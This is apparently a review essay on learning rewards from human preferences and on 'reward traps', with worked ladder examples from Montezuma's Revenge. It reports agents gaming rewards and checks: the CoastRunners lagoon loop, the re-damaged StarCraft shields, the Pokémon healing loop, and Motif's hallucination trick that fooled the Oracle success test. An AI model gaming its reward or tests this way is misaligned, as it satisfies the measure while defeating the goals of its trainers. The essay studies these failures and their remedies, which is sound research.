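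The recording of the agent on the ladder seems most likely to come from a run with synthetic labels. If it does, nobody's expectations influenced the labels, so Theorem 2 cannot explain the conflation in that recording, even if it explains conflation in agents trained on human labels.

In Private Eye, the agent's pacing below the suspect's window fits their account, because the position is useful for catching him. They reasonably don't count its missed jumps as conflation. A missed jump brings the capture no closer, so if it earns reward, the reward model is failing to distinguish a near miss from a success.

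They also doubt that a learned reward will be an exact weighted average of reward and value outside small examples, so the formal definition is probably too strict for real settings. Theorem 1 covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to future work.

### Judging decisions instead of positions

Theorem 2 depends on people preferring clips that end in good positions. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge how well the agent acted. In a task where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, one clip might show the agent taking two steps towards the goal and another might show it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard method treats them as equally good. Most people would prefer the clip where the agent moves towards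 the goal.

Their measure is *regret*, the amount of return that the agent gave up by not acting optimally. When actions have predictable results and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

Here $V^*$ is the value of a state under an optimal policy. The clip that heads for the goal has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent has spent two steps and needs two more to get back. The same quantity can be written as a sum over the agent's actions. The *optimal advantage* of an action compares it with the best action available in that state:

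$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

An action's advantage is 0 if it is the best action and negative otherwise. Regret is the sum of these advantages with the sign reversed, so a person who follows this model prefers the clip with the higher total advantage.

Regret depends on where the clip began, which is the important difference from Theorem 2. An annotator who judges only the final position prefers waiting on the rung to waiting on the floor. An annotator who judges decisions has little reason to, because the explorer wastes 25 steps in both clips. She also prefers the climb to waiting on the rung, whereas the first annotator would call a tie. Her labels would train the reward model not to reward time spent on the rung.

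Knox and colleagues tested which model fits real people better by asking people to compare clips of an agent moving on a grid and say which they preferred. The regret model predicted these choices better than partial return did, and the rewards learned with it tended to produce better policies. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports that a model based on the change in expected return also fitted the data better than partial return. Both better-fitting models account for what a person expects to happen after the clip.

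The regret model requires people to recognise optimal behaviour, which is less likely in a task they don't know well. It also requires them to prefer good decisions to good luck. If an agent buys a lottery ticket and wins, someone who follows the model still marks the purchase down. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way and that the instructions they are given affect which they choose. The Atari contractors were told to judge only the visible outcome, which probably encouraged them to look at where the explorer ended up, though nobody has tested this on the Atari labels.

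### The optimal advantage as a reward

If people choose by regret but researchers apply the standard method, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) analyses what happens when an agent then trains on this approximation as a reward.

Using the exact optimal advantage as the reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the discount factor. The best action in any state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so the most an agent can collect from any state is 0. It gets that only by taking a best action at every step, which is also what the true reward requires. In the earlier ladder example, going down and up again loses 0.163, and standing on the top rung loses 0.082 per step. A reward equal to the state's value would instead give 8.18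 for each step on the rung.

Training an agent with the optimal advantage as its reward amounts to potential-based shaping with each state's optimal value as its potential. This makes learning easier, because the best action in each state has the highest immediate reward. In tests on 100 grids, agents learned faster from both the exact advantage and an approximation based on 100,000 synthetic labels than from the true reward.

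The labels don't determine the overall level of the reward. They only compare totals over clips of equal length, so adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change the predicted choices. The reward model may therefore predict 0.2 for the best action in every state instead of 0. If the episode ends when the explorer takes the key, going straight there collects 0.2 on each of 20 steps, about 3.6 after discounting. Standing on the rung forever collects about 0.12 per step, about 12 after discounting. On the ladder, any addition above about 0.1 makes staying the better choice. A negative addition gives the agent a reason to end the episode quickly, even by failing.

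Knox and colleagues tested this on 90 very small grids. They generated labels with the regret model and trained 1,080 approximations, varying the number of labels, their noise and the length of the clips. For each approximation, they compared an agent that maximised the total of the predictions with one that took the action with the highest prediction in each state. Adding a constant to every prediction does not affect the second agent, because it only compares actions. The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs and differently in 75.

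If some loop has a positive total learned reward, an agent that maximises total reward will never finish. The researchers therefore predicted that it would do worse than the other agent in tasks that ought to end and better in tasks that ought to continue. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will always finish, so they predicted the reverse. These predictions were correct in 73 of the 75 runs, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

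As a partial remedy, they also extended some clips past the end of the episode, with the agent remaining in the final state and earning nothing. Comparisons with these clips give the labels a fixed zero. In 30 larger grids, the remedy brought the prediction for the best action closer to 0, though not all the way. Agents that maximised the total did poorly without the remedy.

The Atari experiments avoided this problem by removing episode boundaries, since an added constant makes no difference to an agent that plays indefinitely. Errors that vary from state to state could still create a trap. A trip down the ladder and back loses only 0.163 under the exact advantage, so the loop gives a positive total reward if the prediction errors around it add up to more than that. The Atari reward model also didn't take the agent's action as an input, so it could only represent an advantage through the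 movement visible in its four frames.

Knox and colleagues think that learning something close to the optimal advantage may explain why the standard method often works in practice. Their experiments show that this is possible, but a program that followed the regret model generated all the labels, and people's labels may fit that model less well. Knox and colleagues warn against relying on the standard method because it often biases an agent towards finishing or not finishing.

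They apply the same idea to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers who fine-tune these models on preferences usually treat each reply as a complete task, as if the discount factor were 0, even though a conversation has many turns. This is hard to justify if the learned function is a reward, because it ignores everything that happens after the reply. But if the function is an optimal advantage, choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right way to use it.

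### Learning the reward and the value separately

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose to keep the standard method's formula but change the score that it gives each clip. The new score adds the future reward that the person expects after the last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

They call this the *bootstrapped return*. Training fits both functions, *r* and *V*, to the labels at once. Afterwards the agent trains only on *r*. The function *V* represents the person's expectations, which don't have to be correct.

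The ladder labels that no reward for the rung could explain now fit exactly. If the reward is 0 everywhere, including on the top rung, and the top rung has a value of 2 and the floor a value of 0, then the climbing and waiting clips each score 2 and the floor clip scores 0. The labels can distinguish reward from value because reward counts at every step of a clip, while value counts only at the end.

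The guarantee depends on two assumptions. The first is that some reward function expresses what the person wants in the long run. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it, and that she imagines every future with the same picture of how the agent behaves and how the world works. In that picture, the state in which a clip ends can't affect the long-run average. Under these assumptions, a suitable pair of *r* and *V* exists, and in any pair that fits her preferences between clips, *r* expresses her true goals.

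Marklund and Van Roy also considered people who choose in other ways. The table shows whether each method recovers a reward that matches the person's goals, given unlimited labels and an agent that knows how its environment works.

| What people's choices depend on | Learning with partial return | Learning with advantage | Learning with bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
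| Advantage, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with incorrect beliefs | No | No | No |
| Reward plus expected future reward | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return does at least as well as the others in every row. Its special case where *V* is 0 everywhere covers choices based only on the reward inside the clip.

The advantage model can't separate what a person wants from what she thinks will work, so her false beliefs can distort the reward inferred from her preferences. In one of the paper's examples, a robot has to reach a treasure on the right of a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, so she prefers clips in which it goes left. An agent that knows the grid doesn't wrap around, and assumes that she knows this too, concludes that something on the left must be rewarding. If she instead chooses by bootstrapped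 return, her mistake appears as a high value for the left edge, and the reward stays with the treasure.

The paper's only experiment uses a grid of 25 cells and simulated people. Two of them want the robot to reach the same corner, but they make different choices because one believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. From short clips that ended in different cells, the method recovered the same reward from both, with an average error of about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took about 15,000 comparisons per person.

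That is more than twice the 6,800 labels in the full Atari schedule, for a far smaller environment. The comparison is rough, because the method learned a separate number for each cell, while a neural network can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones. But another result from the grid suggests that Montezuma's Revenge would be difficult. When the researchers made the simulated values two, four or eight times as large, learning slowed significantly, because differences in value outweighed differences in reward. Clips from Montezuma's Revenge seldom contain any points, so nearly all of an annotator's choices would carry information about value and very few about reward. Comparing clips that end in the same state removes the effect of value and sped up learning on the grid, but two randomly chosen clips from an Atari game will almost never end in the same state.

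The model also leaves out some of what people do. It scores the climb and the waiting equally, although a person who judges decisions would prefer the climb. Marklund and Van Roy suggest adding a term for the clip's starting state, which would let the model also cover regret in predictable environments. They don't address people who see only part of what the agent does. In their 2025 paper with Infanger, they acknowledge that perfectly separating means from ends may be too difficult, and Theorem 1 shows that in some environments even a slight mixing of the two is enough to keep the agent from its goal.

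## Other game-playing agents caught by rewarded side behaviours

An agent can learn to treat a means as an end without any preference labels if a programmer rewards the means directly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm describe an agent that had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

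If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, the agent can earn it by riding in circles. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it is rewarded for coming about 60 metres closer to a distant goal in the first half of each lap and loses nothing for riding back in the second. If the goal is a kilometre away, 17 laps earn more than riding straight there. Circling meets all three conditions for a reward trap, provided the agent can keep riding for long enough. Randløv and Alstrøm add that such circles are physically very stable, which helps an agent that is still learning to balance.

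### Targets and shields that come back

In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI reported a similar loop in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but human players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect this aim. In their description, which Dharna and colleagues quote, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its laps to hit them just as they reappeared. It kept doing this even though it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

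The agent's average score was 20% higher than human players', so anyone who looked only at the score would have thought it was an excellent racer. The researchers also reported that the loop earned more than the agent could get by completing the course normally, which satisfies the third condition. The comparison with human players doesn't prove by itself that the agent was in a trap, since a better racer might have scored higher still.

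*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit of one army. The aim is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also includes points for damaging and killing enemies. Some enemies are Protoss, a race whose shields grow back, and damage to a shield counted towards the reward. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped to build the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents spared Protoss units they could have killed, let their shields recover and then damaged them again for more reward.

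Samvelyan's account is a recollection without figures, like many of the 26 cases in that collection. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the same loop in a battle of three units against five Protoss units, where the agents' total reward rose while their win rate fell. The falling win rate is good evidence of a trap, since reward alone could also rise for an ideal agent that attacked shields for most of the battle and won just before time ran out. Dharna and colleagues say the designers patched the exploit, although the 2021 result suggests that it survived in at least some versions or settings.

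Agents trained without the shaped reward found a different shortcut. Jakob Foerster, who also worked on the benchmark, recalls that they learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. The agents were rewarded for winning and had no side behaviour to repeat, so this was not a reward trap.

### Points without progress in NetHack and Atari

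In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to descend about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and return to the surface. An agent rewarded only for finishing the game would have nothing to learn from, so researchers usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches deeper levels. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there.

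The organisers' report, *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), explains that teams were ranked first by number of ascensions and then by median score. No agent came close to ascending, so the median score decided the order. The game assigned characters of very different strength, and a team could raise its median by keeping the weak ones alive. Some teams deliberately kept their characters on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. This probably contributed to the many deaths from starvation, since a character who doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

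The three best agents were all hand-written programs, so if any of them stayed near the surface, a programmer had chosen that behaviour. The best entry in the neural category also relied heavily on hand-written rules. Elsewhere, agents that learned from the score did descend. The best of those in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) reached level 5.4 on average when playing as a monk, although the paper questions whether the score is enough to train an agent to solve the game.

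Camping also fails the third condition if points are added up without discounting. Hambro and colleagues report that the winning program had a median score of 5,300. A player who ascends scores at least 12,200, and human players who ascend average 6.98 million. Finishing would have earned more, but the competitors stayed near the surface because they were too weak to finish. Discounting could change this for a learning agent. A winning game takes hundreds of thousands of steps, and even with a discount factor of 0.999, a reward 100,000 steps away is worth practically nothing.

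Researchers still train agents on NetHack's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in score at each step as the reward, and reports a separate measure of progress because the score doesn't always match progress towards winning. An agent rewarded this way can still collect reward in a loop, because killing a monster raises the score and returning to the same spot to wait for another doesn't lower it.

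Some Atari games offer a small bonus that the player can collect repeatedly, the kind of loop Machado and colleagues warned about. How much an agent can gain from it depends on when the experimenter stops the game. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, point out that most recent studies stopped a game after 30 minutes, while Machado and colleagues stopped it after five. Suppose an agent can collect a 50-point bonus every ten seconds, and playing the game properly brings 5,000 points. The bonus alone brings 1,500 points in five minutes and 9,000 in 30, so the agent scores more by looping only under the longer limit.

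Toromanoff and colleagues recommend letting games run for up to 100 hours, but stopping any game after five minutes without reward. They added the five-minute rule because emulator bugs sometimes left agents stuck in a game that never ended. The rule would not stop an agent in a reward trap, because that agent keeps scoring. Over 100 hours, the bonus in the example would earn the agent 1.8 million points.

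### The healing reward in Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a 1996 role-playing game in which the player explores a large map with a team of up to six creatures that fight other creatures. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. An agent had to beat Brock, the leader of the first gym, and cross a cave called Mt. Moon to reach Cerulean City, where it had further tasks. Because skilled human players needed about 11,000 button presses to reach the city, the researchers added four rewards for intermediate progress.

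| Reward | Payment | Can the agent earn it repeatedly? |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each important battle won or step of the story completed | No, each event counts once |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new position on the map | No, each position counts once per episode |
| Levels | 0.5 for each level the team gains, and 0.125 once its levels total 22 | Only by gaining further levels |
| Healing | 2.5 times the share of its health that each creature regains | Yes |

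The researchers had reduced the reward for higher levels partly to discourage the agent from fighting wild creatures endlessly. They meant the healing reward to encourage useful behaviour, such as using potions and visiting Poké Centers, where the team recovers and where it restarts after a defeat. But the agent lost no reward when a creature was hurt, so it could earn the healing reward each time a creature was hurt and then healed. Restoring one creature from no health to full health earned 2.5, more than an event and as much as 500 new positions.

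The agents that started with a creature called Bulbasaur found a way to repeat this. In Mt. Moon they fought wild Zubats, which drain health from their opponents. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed also drains health, so the two creatures kept taking health from each other and the battle hardly ever ended. The agents collected the healing reward throughout, then went to a Poké Center for more before Bulbasaur fainted.

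The researchers also trained agents without the healing reward. The table gives averages over five training runs, with human players for comparison.

| Player | Reached Cerulean City | Heals | Poké Center visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle, all rewards | 85% | 13 | 19 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 91% | 1 | 0 |
| Charmander, all rewards | 53% | 26 | 58 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 88% | 3 | 0 |
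| Bulbasaur, all rewards | 0% | 399 | 88 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 26% | 9 | 0 |
| Human players | 100% | 23 | 13 |

The Bulbasaur agents learned part of the game, beating Brock in 95% of episodes and entering Mt. Moon in 94%, but none crossed it. Comparing them with human players gives a rough check of whether the healing loop was a trap. People completed about 20 more events than these agents and visited slightly fewer positions, for a net advantage of about 39 in reward. The agents healed about 376 more times. If heals were of similar size in both groups, the agents earned more in total as long as an average heal restored over 4% of one creature's health. The calculation leaves out levels, but a Poké Center visit can easily restore far more than 4%, so the third condition was probably met.

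Discounting favours the loop even more. With Pleines and colleagues' discount factor of 0.997, an event 1,000 steps away is worth only about 0.10 now, the same as immediately restoring 4% of one creature's health. Discounting also affected the agent's choice of first creature when the researchers let it choose. It consistently took Charmander, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, because Charmander was one step closer and the reward for choosing came slightly sooner.

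Under the same reward, agents that started with Squirtle usually avoided the exploit, probably because Squirtle has no move like Leech Seed. At least one in five runs by agents that started with Charmander, agents that chose their own creature, and agents that had a memory found a different loop. In this loop, the agent fought wild creatures near its home town and went back to the player's mother, who heals the team for free. But frequent healing is not enough to identify a trap. Agents that played with faster text and no battle animations healed 48 times on average, and 93% of them reached Cerulean City, the highest share of any group.

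Without the healing reward, however, the agents almost entirely stopped visiting Poké Centers, so when the whole team fainted they had to start again from their home town. The effect on progress was mixed, although Pleines and colleagues conclude that performance generally fell. With each of the three assigned creatures, a larger share of agents reached Cerulean City without the reward. But the share of Squirtle agents that went on to beat the city's gym leader fell from 27% to 7%, and among agents that chose their own creature, the share reaching the city fell from 75% to 45%. Results also varied widely between runs.

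When the researchers made the navigation reward ten times as large, the agents avoided battles and menus to save time for exploring, and only 4% beat Brock. They also visited fewer positions than the original agents (3,284 compared with 4,275). Each position earned a reward only once per episode, so the agents could not keep collecting it in a loop, and this was not a reward trap. An agent with no navigation reward did even worse, visiting 35 positions on average and achieving none of the milestones.

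Dharna and colleagues describe a loop that Peter Whidden, one of the researchers, had run into in an earlier version of his own agent. He wanted the agent to explore, so he rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from the ones it had already seen. The agent soon left the first room but then stayed in one part of the starting town. Moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new combinations on the screen there, so the agent could earn rewards by repeating the same behaviour, which was easier than travelling to the next town. Whidden found the cause by looking at the place where the agent was stuck, and fixed it by requiring a larger difference between screens.

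A reward for health doesn't have to create a loop. In *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025), agents that battle other players lose as much reward when their creature is hurt as they gain when it recovers. Winning has a weight of 100, while a full recovery earns 1. The paper still reports agents using recovery moves to prolong battles they have clearly lost. A win would earn far more, so this is not a reward trap. The agents seem to be collecting what little reward they can once winning is out of reach, and discounting may give them another reason to delay the loss.

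### Motif and the language model's preferences

The rewards in these examples came from game designers and researchers, but Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, used a language model instead. NetHack shows a short message on 10–20% of its screens, such as "You kill the newt!" The team sampled 500,000 pairs of screens and had Meta's Llama 2 judge from the messages which screen in each pair showed better play, if either did. They instructed it to prefer agents that increase the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. They then trained a reward model on these preferences with the same Bradley–Terry formula as in the Atari experiments, and kept it frozen while the agents trained.

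Many of the messages with the highest predicted reward describe steps towards something else, such as "The door opens." and "You find a hidden passage." Klissarov and colleagues observe that this makes the reward resemble a value function, and suggest that it helps explain why Motif worked so well. Agents trained only on the language model's preferences scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. But Marklund and colleagues warn about mixing reward and value in this way. The reward can also include mistaken expectations, as when Llama 2 preferred a message about "a staircase up" on the grounds that the stairs might lead deeper into the dungeon.

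In most of the experiments, the agent trained on a weighted sum of this reward and the reward from the task:

$$r_{\text{effective}} = \alpha_1\, r_{\text{int}} + \alpha_2\, r$$

Here $r_{\text{int}}$ is the reward based on the language model's preferences, and $r$ is the reward from the task, such as 50 for reaching a certain place. The weight α₁ was 0.1. In tasks where reward was rare, α₂ was 10, so success added 500 to the sum.

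Before adding the rewards, the researchers reduced the payment for repeated messages. They set the reward to zero for messages below a threshold, which was the median of the predicted rewards, and divided the rest by the cube of a count:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{r_\phi}{N^3}$$

Here $r_\phi$ is the reward model's prediction, and *N* is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. If the reward for the first appearance is 1, the second brings 1/8 and the third 1/27. The total never exceeds about 1.20, however often the message appears. On the ladder in Montezuma's Revenge, a bonus of 0.2 that shrank in this way would add up to at most 0.24, far less than the reward for the key.

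The limit applies separately to each message, such as "You kill the newt!" or "You kill the gecko!", so the agent can still earn a lot of reward by killing many kinds of monsters. The message counts reset every episode, but within an episode they let the reward depend on what has already happened, which the Atari reward model could not do.

Klissarov and colleagues tested the agent without the division. The language model favoured picking up and using objects such as weapons and armour, which is normally sensible in NetHack. But the version of the game used for the score task lacked the actions needed to use them. The agent got into "never-ending loops" pursuing things it could not achieve, and it scored worse. With the division, any exponent in a wide range above zero worked well.

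These loops nearly fit the definition of a reward trap. The rewarded behaviour looked like progress and the agent could repeat it. But a language model judged what to reward, so a person chose the reward only indirectly, by writing the instructions. The third condition is harder to check because the score task has no natural end and the paper doesn't compare the reward from the loops with the reward from better play.

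Motif is better known for a different failure. In one task, the agent received a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. Motif succeeded in about 30% of episodes according to the original paper, or 40% according to Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on the task without human demonstrations. The researchers examined how the agent played and found that it almost never left the first level.

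The agent waited there, sometimes for thousands of turns, until it met a monster called a yellow mold, which it killed and ate. Eating the mold made the character hallucinate, so other monsters appeared on the screen as random creatures. The agent stopped attacking them and tried to survive until one appeared as the Oracle. The program that checked for success detected what seemed to be the Oracle next to the character and marked the task complete.

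This behaviour came from an error in the test for success, much like the platform bug in Montezuma's Revenge. It was not a reward trap, because the agent passed the test rather than repeating a rewarded step instead of finishing. The researchers corrected the test by requiring that the character not be hallucinating. Motif could still solve the corrected task, though less often.

The language model's reward contributed to the exploit, because an agent trained only on the reward for finding the Oracle never discovered it, probably for lack of the skill to survive long enough. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that rewards which each produce acceptable behaviour alone can produce unwanted behaviour together. The result also depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt was reworded with nearly the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon to look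 for the real Oracle, even though the test had not been corrected.

### Progress rewards in newer agents

Language models have improved greatly since Llama 2, but recent work on these games offers little evidence about whether their judgements of progress would still create loops. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* rewards its language agent with the NetHack score, not a model's opinion of its progress. In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) wrote their own rewards for the opening tasks of Pokémon Red. They report that agents in this game often end up in action loops, open menus repeatedly or wander about, and they added several mechanisms to detect and discourage this. These problems aren't necessarily reward traps, since an agent may also open menus because it has not yet learned what to do.

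Motif without its counts is therefore still the most direct example here of a language model's preferences leading a game agent into loops. The loops arose because the model's advice was sensible in general, but the agent couldn't follow it in the game. A model that knew NetHack better would probably make fewer mistakes about the game, such as misreading the staircase, but it could still give the same advice unless it also knew which actions the agent had.

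### Where the rewards came from

The clearest traps were all positive cycles, in which the agent could keep earning reward by repeating the same loop. The bicycle rode away from the goal after riding towards it, the targets in the lagoon reappeared, the Protoss shields grew back, and the Zubats took away the health that Bulbasaur had just regained.

People chose all these rewards, but in different circumstances. The designers of CoastRunners and NetHack created scores for human players, who usually know what the game is about and may ignore easy points that don't help them win. Researchers wrote the bicycle, StarCraft II and Pokémon Red rewards for learning agents. Llama 2 judged messages from other agents' games before Motif's agents began to train.

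All of these rewards were fixed in advance. A game keeps awarding points by the same rules however absurdly the agent behaves, whereas a person watching a boat circle a lagoon can stop approving of it. These cases show how easily a fixed reward can create a loop, but they can't show how often people would reward the same loop while watching it.

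## Ways to guide an agent without trapping it

A reward for climbing can lead the explorer towards the key and then keep him from taking it. A good remedy still guides him towards the key, but also gets him off the ladder and takes no more human time than the task is worth.

### Correcting the agent while it trains

A person who keeps labelling clips of the agent's play during training can discourage a bad habit when it appears. Ibarz and colleagues argue that exploitation of the reward model shows up in these clips once it makes up a significant share of the play. They compare this to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it. In their experiments, exploitation persisted only when the reward model was frozen, but reward pits arose even while contractors were still labelling new clips.

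The two findings are compatible if live feedback removes only behaviour that the annotator recognises as wrong. In Hero, the frozen reward model rewarded shots that missed the spider, and anyone watching could have seen that they missed. But a contractor who watches the explorer climb towards the key sees nothing wrong, and she may approve of the same climb in every clip she judges.

Suppose annotators prefer a clip of the explorer climbing up to one of him standing still 88% of the time, and prefer standing still to climbing down 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, climbing up earns 2 more than standing still, and climbing down earns 0.4 less. If standing still earns 0, each trip down and up again earns 1.6. As the agent repeats this loop, annotators see more clips of climbs and descents, but if they keep choosing in the same proportions, the loop keeps its reward. To remove it,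 they would have to prefer standing still to climbing down as often as they prefer climbing up to standing still.

Short clips also hide the repetition, because in 1.7 seconds the explorer's fortieth climb looks like his first. An annotator who watched him for a minute would probably notice that he was getting nowhere. But at a minute per clip, watching 6,800 pairs would take about 227 hours, whereas the full schedule in the Atari study took about nine hours.

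With more synthetic labels, the agent in the ladder recording would probably have left the ladder, but labels from a contractor who preferred to see it on the rung might have kept it there.

### Training a new agent on the same reward

Live correction may produce a good agent without producing a good reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing learned rewards and training new agents on them from scratch. They call the original agent the *sampler*, because its play supplies the clips, and the new one the *relearner*. All their labels were synthetic.

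In one experiment with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, researchers varied the sampler's practice between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of labels the same. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents (relearners) on each. Samplers with more practice earned more true reward, but their relearners earned less. The researchers suspect that a well-practised sampler supplies mostly clips of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements every new agent starts with.

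In a second experiment, the agent had to stay in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The samplers mostly stayed in the correct room, so the labels contained little information about the other room, and a single neural network could predict high rewards there without evidence. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with close to zero true reward. When the researchers averaged the predictions of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler.

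Averaging the five networks takes no extra human time, and it could free the explorer if one network had rewarded the top rung by accident. It would not help if the annotators themselves preferred the rung, because all five networks would learn the same preference. The tasks were also much simpler than Atari games, and McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether the failures Ibarz and colleagues saw with frozen reward models have the same cause.

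### Demonstrations

A demonstration shows the explorer leaving the ladder as well as climbing it. In the Atari study, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the recordings, usually a single round of play, improved results significantly in the games where demonstrations helped. Half the recordings worked about as well as all of them. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than agents with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations.

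Ibarz and colleagues conclude that demonstrations can guide exploration consistently, which their annotators' preferences did not do. But the reward pits appeared even though all their runs with human labels included demonstrations. Training pushed the agent to value the expert's action above the alternatives, but balanced this against what the agent learned from the predicted rewards. If the ladder brings enough predicted reward, the agent can learn to stay there even though the expert never did.

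Salimans and Chen avoided this conflict by using their demonstration only for starting points and keeping the game's score as the reward. The agent earned no points on the ladder, so the reward didn't encourage it to stay there. Their method needs only one recording, but the trainer must be able to restart the environment from any point, which is easy in an emulator but difficult with a physical robot.

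Demonstrations can make an agent worse if the demonstrator plays poorly. In Enduro, the expert scored well below the trained agents, and adding recordings of the expert's play lowered the agents' performance. In Breakout, the expert never tunnelled through the wall of bricks. The automatic labels ranked these recordings above the agent's own play, which lowered the agent's performance.

For some tasks, no one can give a demonstration. An annotator can still help, because they only have to recognise a good result. For example, someone who can't steer a robot arm precisely enough to stack blocks can still see which of two stacks is closer to being finished.

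### Feedback that only guides exploration

Torne, Balsells and colleagues (2023), in *Breadcrumbs to the Goal*, use people's judgements of progress without turning them into reward. They point out that a reward function does two jobs: it defines what counts as success, and it leads the agent there. In their method, Human Guided Exploration (HuGE), people help only with the second. Training works as follows:

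1. The agent keeps a record of every state it has visited.
2. From time to time, a person looks at two of these states and says which is closer to the goal.
3. A neural network, the *goal selector*, learns from these answers to estimate each state's distance from the goal.
4. The system picks a visited state, called a *breadcrumb*, usually one that the selector considers close to the goal.
5. The agent travels to the breadcrumb and then acts at random for a while, which may take it somewhere new.
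6. The agent learns from its recordings by *hindsight relabelling*. Wherever it ended up, the system treats that place as if it had been the goal, and the agent learns to imitate the actions that led there.

If $d(g)$ is the estimated distance between state $g$ and the goal, the probability of choosing $g$ as the breadcrumb is

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{-\alpha d(g)}}{\sum_{g'} e^{-\alpha d(g')}}$$

The sum covers all visited states, and α sets how closely the system follows the selector. When α is 0, the system picks states at random.

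Suppose α is 1, the selector puts the floor at a distance of 3 and the top rung at 1, and the explorer has visited only these two places. He heads for the top rung in 88% of his attempts. There he tries random actions. He gains nothing by standing still, because no reward is involved. Once an attempt happens to end with the key in his hand, he learns from the recording how to fetch it. The trainer can then set the key as his goal, and he goes there without stopping to collect anything on the ladder. This would work even if the annotators had wrongly judged the rung to be closer to the goal than the key. He would make many unnecessary trips to the rung during training, but his goal afterwards would still be the key.

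The researchers compared HuGE with other methods on six simulated tasks, using a program to provide the labels. The table shows how far the agents were from the goal after training, averaged over four runs. The units differ between tasks.

| Task | HuGE | Reward model learned from preferences | Labelling program's score used as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing four rooms | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
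| Maze | 0.8 | 18.5 | 0.0 |
| Pushing a puck round walls | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Opening three kitchen fittings | 0.67 | 3.43 | 2.84 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.0 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
| Building a small castle | 0.36 | 12.54 | 12.75 |

The last column is the most informative because its agents' reward was the same measure of progress that the program used to label states for HuGE. They solved the maze and came close in the four rooms, but made little progress in the two building tasks. These failures were not necessarily reward traps, since an agent penalised for its distance from the goal may get stuck behind a wall even when going round would earn it more reward. The agents in the last two columns also used a different learning algorithm from HuGE, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of keeping feedback out of the reward.

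HuGE also worked despite bad feedback. In the four rooms, the researchers added so much noise to the labels that the selector favoured three places, only one of which was the goal. The agent took longer but still learned to reach the goal. It also succeeded, though more slowly, when they stopped training the selector partway through, whereas freezing the Atari reward models led to collapse in three games.

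The human effort was small. For the kitchen task, 109 volunteers, recruited from the researchers' acquaintances, gave 2,678 labels. Thirty labels took less than two minutes on average, so the total was about three hours. Agents trained with these labels did better than those trained with synthetic labels. On a real robot, one annotator gave 150 labels over six hours while the robot learned to draw the letter U. Learning to pick up and place objects took about 130 labels and 20 or 30 hours of training (the paper gives both figures). For both tasks, the robot started from five demonstrations.

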